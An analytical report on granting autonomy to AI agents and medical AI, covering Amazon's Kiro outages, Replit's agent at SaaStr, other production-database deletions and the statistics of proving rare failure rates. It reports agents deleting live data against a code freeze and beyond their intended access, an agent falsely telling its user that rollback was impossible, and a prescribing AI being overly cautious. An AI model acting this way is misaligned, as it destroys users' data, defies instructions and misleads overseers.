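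No outside group appears to have repeated Anthropic's test or its analysis of real sessions. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers use it more.

### Whether agents have too little autonomy

Six months before the change, in its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic argued that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The tester study later gave this argument some support.

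The February study found that experienced users chose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users and also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

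The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took a less favorable view of the same result, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but they still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. The most common was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A person who often corrects an agent's approach may be paying attention, but a destructive command can finish before they react.

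These users had also chosen to turn automatic approval on, and others who disliked the results may have stopped using Claude Code before they became experienced. The new default gives agents the same freedom even when their users are new, and the February study can't show how well new users would supervise them.

In that study, Anthropic also called Claude's stops to ask for clarification an important kind of oversight. Claude made them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. The new default may therefore weaken a safeguard that Anthropic had used to argue that people needn't approve everything.

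Anthropic claimed that there is a "deployment overhang", a gap between what agents can handle and what people let them do. To support this, it also cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, 99.9% of Claude Code's turns were shorter than about 42 minutes.

Anthropic acknowledged that those two numbers measure different things. Five hours is how long a person would need, while 42 minutes is how long Claude ran, and a fast agent might do five hours of human work in less than 42 minutes. METR's test also had no real-world consequences, so the success rate doesn't show how much damage the failures could do.

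Anthropic's own data are somewhat stronger evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The growth was steady and didn't jump when a new model appeared, which suggests that users were partly learning to trust abilities the models already had. Users attempting larger tasks or Anthropic improving the product could also explain the growth.

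Even if agents can do more than they are allowed to do, that isn't necessarily a mistake. If autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argue, a company may have good reason to restrict a capable agent where one error could do serious harm. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. They may be right, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all have a commercial interest in the claim because they sell the models.

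On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team customers in most of its other apps the following week. It specified that the figures in its August article apply only to Claude Code. In its February study, Anthropic had noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort.

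## Agents with access to live systems at Amazon and SaaStr

Amazon sells coding agents and wants its own engineers to use them, so the executives who set its internal targets also have a product to promote. Amazon released its main coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. That November, senior vice presidents Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell told engineers in a memo that Kiro was now the company's recommended tool, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*. They asked for feedback to improve Kiro and said Amazon wouldn't support additional AI coding tools from other companies. Within weeks, Kiro was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business.

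### Targets for using AI and releasing code

According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and managers tracked adoption closely. Developers could meet this target without giving an agent any autonomy, because asking an assistant one coding question a week counts the same as letting an agent work unattended all week.

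Amazon's retail division had more demanding targets, according to an internal document seen by Business Insider and summarized in People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*. The division was guiding more than 2,100 engineering teams to build AI into their work. About 60% of its teams had adopted "AI-native" practices by February 2026, and it expected to reach 80%. Most teams were supposed to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 aimed for ten times the output. Amazon's most senior executives followed their progress.

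A target for release speed puts much more pressure on human approval than a target for weekly use. If a team makes 100 releases a week and an engineer spends half an hour reviewing each, review takes 50 hours. At 300 releases, it takes 150. Unless the team finds another 100 hours, it has to review less carefully or let some changes through unread.

In the document, the managers cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target, but also advised teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets". People Matters lists measures including monthly active users, actions such as generating an output, and employees' opinions of the tools. None of them counts outages, which Amazon reviews separately.

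Employees also built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked them by how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) they used. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway, according to a Financial Times report cited by Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

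Amazon closed the KiroRank leaderboard in May 2026. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Treadwell told staff, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard was never an official target, but it shows that a visible number can change how people use agents. An agent doing a pointless task can still break something, so such use raises the expected loss without saving time.

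By October, Amazon's senior engineers were openly criticizing such measures. In a memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they called token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could do harm. They also wrote that these measures correlate well with the results that matter. Part of that correlation could be a selection effect. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon's new guidelines for engineers emphasize results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

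### The Cost Explorer outage

AWS customers use a tool called Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending. In December 2025, it stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. (A region is a group of data centers in one part of the world.) The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Amazon publicly disputed the story. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and an article by GeekWire give both accounts:

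| Question | Financial Times' report | Amazon's response |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | Acknowledges a "brief" interruption, without giving a duration in its public post |
| What did the agent do? | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Acknowledges that AI tools were involved but calls this a coincidence. Its post doesn't mention a deletion |
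| What access did it have? | The same permissions as the engineer, with no second person's approval | Acknowledges that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| What was the cause? | Employees blamed engineers for letting an agent work without intervention | Denies that AI was the cause and blames misconfigured access controls |
| Was there a second AWS outage? | Yes, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer | Denies it. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon |

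Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is true of the permissions, because Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment if the engineer's account had lacked the right to do so. But it doesn't follow that using an agent made no difference. Two things have to happen for an outage like this:

chance of an outage = chance of a destructive attempt × chance that nothing stops it

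Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer mistakenly tries to delete a live environment in one of every 100,000 jobs, and an agent does so in one of every 10,000. If the permissions allow every attempt, the agent causes ten times as many outages. If a second reviewer stops 90% of the agent's attempts, the agent causes outages at the same rate as an engineer working without a reviewer. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not give error rates.

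Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless a user changes this setting. So either someone approved the deletion, or someone had allowed Kiro to act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the second. If so, the cautious default was no longer in place when it was needed. If an engineer did approve the deletion, the case would resemble Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

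AWS afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This is consistent with Amazon's explanation of user error, since a second reviewer can also catch a person's mistakes, although The Decoder sees a tension between the two. The new rule shows that AWS had allowed changes to live systems with less review than it now considers necessary.

Amazon received no customer inquiries about the outage, so the loss was probably small. The AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Similar permissions on a system that stores customers' data could have led to a much larger loss.

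### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents within a week in early March 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, and Amazon blamed a software deployment (*‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg, 2026).

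Treadwell, who oversees the technology behind Amazon's store, used a regular weekly meeting to examine the incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell wrote that the company hadn't fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

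Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that the error had a broader impact than its systems should have allowed.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon's correction covers incidents from a single week, while the deleted passage described several months. "GenAI-assisted changes" could also include changes that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice. The deletion is hard to interpret because an employee could have been removing an embarrassing fact or correcting a mistake.

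In the incident that Amazon acknowledges, the AI tool had the lowest level of autonomy. It only gave advice and the engineer decided what to do, but this human control didn't prevent the error. A person's approval adds little protection if the tool is their only source of information.

The new review steps are also disputed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the senior reviews as fact and treats them as a sign that Amazon was putting people back in control.

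Business Insider, also citing internal documents, separately reported a 90-day "code safety reset". It covered about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV adds that engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. These requirements would be consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

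Extra reviews conflict with the target of releasing software three times as fast. In the earlier example, a team that triples its releases and requires two half-hour reviews of each spends 300 hours a week on review instead of 50. Amazon limited the added review time by restricting the reset to its most critical systems and to 90 days.

### Whether the targets led to the access decisions

The push to use Kiro came before the December outage, but the timing doesn't show that the push caused engineers to give the agent too much access. The retail document is weak evidence of a causal link because its adoption figures are from February 2026 and it covers a different part of the company from AWS. The 80% target for developers is more relevant, although a developer could meet it without giving an agent access to a live system.

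An Amazon software developer told the Guardian that management strongly encouraged AI use to speed up development, although she and many of her colleagues didn't feel much faster, according to People Matters. Another Amazon engineer said in an interview for Nolan (2026), *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people relied on AI so much that they had stopped reviewing code altogether. Engineers under pressure to work faster may be less likely to question an agent's plan or ask for narrower permissions. But a few interviews can't show how common these experiences were, and neither person was describing the December outage.

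The Financial Times' account suggests a simpler explanation. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Kiro therefore received whatever access the engineer already had, and nobody needed to consult a productivity figure. The engineer might even have had excessive permissions before Kiro existed.

No published evidence shows that anyone at Amazon granted access to meet a target. The targets may have contributed by making people use agents more often and check them less, but this is unproven. Amazon could test it by comparing permissions and outages across teams that adopted Kiro at different times.

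Such a comparison should include total outages as well as outages per release, because more frequent releases can cause more outages even if each release is as safe as before. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, told Nolan that an increase in output is very easy to measure but its later consequences are not.

Amazon continued to promote more agent autonomy after the outages. In August 2026, it released Kiro Crew, which lets several agents carry out tasks such as incident investigations and migrations without active supervision, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). In November, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) announced that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer.

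Writing such a program is a comparatively safe job for agents, because people can test it before release and a mistake in the code doesn't immediately affect a live service. Agents' success at this job therefore gives little indication of how often they would damage a live system.

### Replit's agent at SaaStr

The best-known case of an agent deleting a company's data happened several months before the Cost Explorer outage. Replit sells a service for vibe coding, in which people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding". In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, used Replit to build an app and posted about his progress on X.

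Lemkin had a prototype within hours and was enthusiastic at first. His confidence came from seeing for himself how fast the agent worked, so a more accurate advertised figure wouldn't have protected him.

On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. But the freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and nothing in Replit enforced it. The agent could still change the live database while working on the app. Restricting an agent's permissions can block a destructive change that it attempts despite its instructions, which can only make the attempt less likely.

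The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling the app back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. He also reported that the agent had earlier created thousands of fictional user records, so he already had reason to doubt it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Masad also said the company was working on a mode that would let customers plan changes with the agent without letting it edit the code. Separating the databases was the more important change for this kind of failure because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

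Masad said that such a deletion should never have been possible, accepting that Replit's design was at fault. Amazon blamed the user for the Cost Explorer outage. The difference is partly reasonable, since AWS engineers can configure access themselves, while Replit sells to people who may not know that a development database should be separate from the production one. But in both cases, the company that built the agent could have required stronger protection from the start.

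### Deletions in 2026

Similar deletions continued with newer models. In April 2026, an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The agent deleted them with one request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent had production-level access to Railway during a routine task.

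In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway and an industry that he said markets safety faster than it delivers it. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the loss of months of customer data, but Railway's chief executive later helped restore data. PocketOS needed about 30 hours to get its business running again and expected a full reconstruction to take weeks, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

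Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a live website and its course database while using Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He told readers that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

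Other developers recovered less. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I'm to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

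These cases can't establish how often agents delete live data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks agents completed without causing such damage. Cyera sells data security software and benefits from concern about these failures. Public reports probably also overrepresent dramatic deletions and miss many that companies quietly repaired.

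### Choices, permissions and backups

In each deletion, the agent's choice started the damage and its permissions made the damage possible:

| Case | The agent's choice | What made the deletion possible | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | An engineer's excessive permissions | The service, reportedly after 13 hours |
| SaaStr | Changed a live database despite a freeze | Access to live data during development | The data, through a rollback |
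| Grigorev's website | Deleted live systems after a setup mistake | Permission to execute changes without a separate check | The data, with help from AWS |
| PocketOS | Deleted a live database and its backups | Production-level access | Data, with help from Railway |
| Claude Opus 5 case | Confused a live database with a test one | Unrestricted rights | Part of the data |

The agent's choice contributed most clearly to the damage at SaaStr, where the agent acted against an explicit instruction that a competent employee would probably have followed. Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the same damage fits Grigorev's case better, because a person's setup error gave the automation wrong information about what was safe to delete. An ordinary script might have made the same mistake.

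Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for explanations and published the apologetic replies. They are weak evidence of why the deletions happened, because a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its earlier action. Logs of the commands and the permissions in force are more useful for preventing another deletion.

Reversibility has a large effect on how much autonomy an organization can afford to grant. Return to the invented agent that saves $4 a task, and suppose that deleting a database costs $5 million if the data is lost for good but $50,000 in downtime and repairs if a backup works. The break-even probabilities are:

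- No backup: 1 in 1.25 million, as before
- A backup that always works: 4 / 50,000, or 1 in 12,500

With a reliable backup, the company can tolerate 100 times as many deletions and still break even. If the backup fails one time in ten, the average cost of a deletion is:

0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $545,000

The break-even probability is then about 1 in 136,000, so even a small chance that the backup fails removes most of the benefit. A backup that the agent can delete along with the database, as at PocketOS, is especially likely to fail when the company needs it. To rely on a backup when granting autonomy, a company has to keep it where the agent can't access it and practice restoring from it.

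## Measuring rare failures: hospital software, Utah's prescription pilots and repeated tests

A working backup makes an agent's failures less damaging. A company can also justify autonomy if severe failures are rare enough, but someone has to show that they are. Some vendors advertise very low rates of severe error, and a short calculation shows how much testing it takes to support such a claim.

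### The rule of three

Suppose a vendor tests an agent on n tasks and sees no severe failure. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily stay out of a small test. If the tasks are independent and each has the same chance of failing, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

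(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three estimates the 95% upper confidence limit on a failure rate when no failures have been observed. After 1,000 tasks with no failures, the limit is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The approximation works well above about 30 tasks.

A thousand tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, one in a million or zero. The test alone gives little reason to prefer one of these rates, so the limit is not an estimate of the actual rate. A vendor may have other reasons for claiming a lower rate, such as permissions that make a deletion impossible, but a buyer then has to examine them.

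The same formula gives the number of clean cases a claim requires. The last column assumes that a person needs five minutes to check each case:

| Claimed maximum failure rate | Clean cases needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 |

The hypothetical agent that breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 1.25 million would have to complete 3.75 million tasks without a failure to provide good evidence that its rate is that low, which would take it more than 37 years.

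An agent that just meets its advertised rate will usually fail such a test. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of 300,000 cases without a severe error is 5%. If the true rate is 1 in a million, the chance is about 74%. One severe error doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the vendor would need about 474,000 cases instead of 300,000.

### When the rule fails

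The rule assumes that the checkers notice every severe failure. If they notice only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). If they notice half, a vendor needs 600,000 apparently clean cases to support a claim that severe failures occur in at most 1 in 100,000 cases.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy because an agent's failures often share a cause. Suppose a program misreads drug doses whenever a hospital writes them in a certain format. If a vendor tests 300,000 records from four hospitals that don't use the format, its sample size for this error is four hospitals, not 300,000 records. Finding no errors at those four is compatible with the format causing errors at up to about half of all hospitals.

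Having a second agent check the first may help less than it seems to. If each agent misses one severe error in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, the pair misses one in a million. But Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the second agent misses half of the errors the first one misses, the pair misses one in 2,000.

A test also supports claims only about the conditions it covered. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, and that a vendor should retest whatever a new model, prompt or tool affects. Suppose a customer gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year and the vendor replaces the model every three months. Each version then completes about 25,000 tasks, which can at best support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 8,300 before the count restarts. Restarting from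 zero is too strict after a small change, but the vendor should explain why its older evidence still applies.

Engineers can shorten a test by concentrating on conditions likely to cause failures. Suppose severe errors occur only in the hardest 1% of cases, such as those of patients who take many drugs. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all cases have a severe error, the vendor needs to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the hard cases do. That takes 3,000 hard cases without a severe error, instead of 300,000 ordinary ones. The shorter test depends on the vendor correctly identifying where the errors occur.

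### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment and drafts clinical notes. In its advertising, the company put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is false or misleading output that an AI presents as fact.

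Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated these claims and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office said at least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patient data to the software in real time. The investigation found that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, but this finding does not establish the true error rate.

By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support its claim. It had more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, up to 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. But each summary has to be compared with the patient's record, and at five minutes each, 300,000 comparisons would keep about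 12 people busy for a year. Software could do it faster, but it would miss some errors, and the vendor would have to measure how many.

The rate also depends on which errors count. Suppose that in 300,000 summaries, three contain an invented diagnosis and 30 leave out a dangerous allergy. The rate of severe hallucinations is 1 in 100,000. If omissions count too, the rate of severe errors is 11 in 100,000.

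The settlement addresses this problem by requiring Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. HIPAA Journal reports that the terms last five years, although the attorney general can rescind them after one year if Pieces asks. The settlement imposed no civil penalties, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024).

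Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement also records the denial, according to the law firm Troutman (2024). The case therefore leaves open whether the rate was accurate. It does help future buyers, who can read the definition and ask how many summaries were checked, though a definition doesn't show that the number is right.

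The reported error rate could affect how much hospital staff rely on the software. A hospital that believes the software makes one severe error per 100,000 summaries has little reason to make doctors compare each summary with the record. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital producing 50,000 summaries a year would have about 50 severe errors a year instead of at most one every two years, and fewer people would be checking for them.

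### What US law requires of performance claims

The Texas case relied on a state law against deceptive trade practices. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices and applies to claims made to businesses as well as consumers. Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If they advertise a particular kind of proof, such as a test result, they must have that proof.

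The law sets no minimum sample size. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decides what evidence is reasonable by considering factors such as the kind of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A claim about errors in hospital records would therefore usually need more support than a claim about errors in restaurant recommendations.

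In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent tests had found 53% on general-purpose text. It also alleged that the company had built the underlying model to classify academic writing, so results on that writing didn't apply to the other kinds of text customers wanted to check. The final order prohibits Workado from making claims about such products' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

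The FTC also finalized an order in 2025 against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a real lawyer.

A small test can expose a claim like Workado's, since 100 samples can distinguish 98% accuracy from 53%. But 100 samples would probably show no severe errors whether the true rate was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. For rare failures, requiring the advertiser to already have evidence is more useful than relying on outsiders to test the product, because a regulator can ask to see the 300,000 cases instead of collecting its own.

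### Doctronic and prescription renewals

A vendor's accuracy figure helped persuade Utah to let an AI system make medical decisions. Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs under a state program that temporarily relaxes rules for companies testing AI. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

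The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, describes the process:

1. The patient verifies their identity and photographs a prescription label or pill bottle.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national database.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in the patient's health.
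4. If the renewal fits medical guidelines, the AI sends it to a pharmacy. If the case is complex or raises a safety concern, the AI passes it to a doctor.

The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which its two founders co-wrote with others. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Utah officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead, according to Medical Economics (2026). This is unusually direct evidence that a vendor-reported metric contributed to a decision about autonomy.

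The study measured urgent-care decisions about how to treat new problems, but the state approved the AI for renewals, which require deciding whether an existing treatment is still safe. Renewals may be easier because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but the study can't show how often the AI would overlook a dangerous interaction. Fortune (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its AI matched "human clinician decisions 99.2% of the time", without mentioning that the figure came from urgent care.

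The percentage also counts all disagreements equally. A match rate of 99.2% means four mismatches in 500 cases. Some may have been harmless, and the AI may have been right in others. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. The AI and the clinician may also both have been wrong in some cases where they agreed, so agreement can't establish the rate of severe errors.

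John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that even a small error rate can mean real harm at scale. If a system made 100,000 decisions a year, a mismatch rate of 0.8% would affect 800 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many mismatches injure someone and how many injuries doctors would have caused or prevented in the same cases.

### The first results from Utah

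The agreement divides Doctronic's pilot into three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after it is made. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes less checking in the second stage, with a 10% sample. If doctors check all 1,250 patients in the first two stages and find no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 0.24%. If they check the first 250 and only 100 of the next 1,000, and again find none, the limit is about 0.86%.

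Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing everything in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed that request. At least one of the two approved of the renewal in 97% of cases.

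The 97% agreement rate is generous because only cases in which the first doctor had doubts got a second review, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the other 91% of cases and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in about 83% of all cases.

Doctors disagree with each other too, and a request for more information doesn't mean a renewal was dangerous. Still, the 91% was measured on the approved task and is well below the 99.2% Doctronic had advertised. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

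The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases and passed them to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of these decisions overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients who would otherwise wait for a drug they need, but could also let through more unsafe renewals. Cases from before the change would be weaker evidence about the new version.

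About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users.

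A doctor had to approve every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents reflects the AI and the doctors together and gives little indication of how many incidents the AI would have caused alone. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm that it "becomes aware" of, but the company may never hear about a patient who goes to a hospital elsewhere.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026 and complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system went live. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors were still approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after the partnership began, so the state hadn't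 rushed to expand the AI's autonomy.

Requiring human approval can also harm patients, who may run out of medicine while they wait. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. If faster renewals prevent even a few such deaths, they could justify some errors by the AI. Three months into the pilot, the state didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

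### Nolla's short list of drugs

Nolla Health's AI began issuing acne prescriptions in Utah in October 2026. Unlike Doctronic's AI, it can prescribe a drug that the patient has never taken. The one-year pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The service starts at $4.99 a month.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before Nolla issues it. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. Then a doctor checks a weekly sample.

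If doctors find no severe errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the severe error rate. After 500 patients without a severe error, the limit is 0.6%. If doctors then check 20 prescriptions a week for a year and still find none, the limit for all the reviews combined falls to about 0.2%. These reviews can reveal common mistakes, such as a tendency to confuse acne with another skin condition, but they can't show that the severe error rate is below about 0.2%.

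Whether such limits are good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose each AI prescription saves $39, the price of a video visit with a Doctronic doctor. In the worst case that the clean results allow, the true failure rate equals the upper limit. The company and its patients then break even if the average cost of a severe failure is $39 divided by that limit:

| Pilot | Patients reviewed with no severe error | Upper limit on failure rate | Break-even cost of a failure |
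|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% | $1,300 |
| Nolla, first two stages | 500 | 0.6% | $6,500 |
| Doctronic, first stage | 250 | 1.2% | $3,250 |
| Doctronic, first two stages | 1,250 | 0.24% | $16,250 |

For a skin cream, $6,500 may be enough. The typical bad result is irritation, or several weeks on a treatment that doesn't work. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, is normally a pill, so a list of topical treatments excludes that form. But doctors advise against using some topical drugs, such as tazarotene, during pregnancy, so safety still depends on the exact list and the questions the AI asks.

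A severe error could cost more than $16,250 at Doctronic, whose list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. If a severe error with such a drug costs $500,000, the break-even rate is 1 in about 12,800 renewals. Showing that the true rate is no higher would take about 38,500 renewals without a severe error. Doctronic reviews one-thirtieth as many patients before it moves to sampling.

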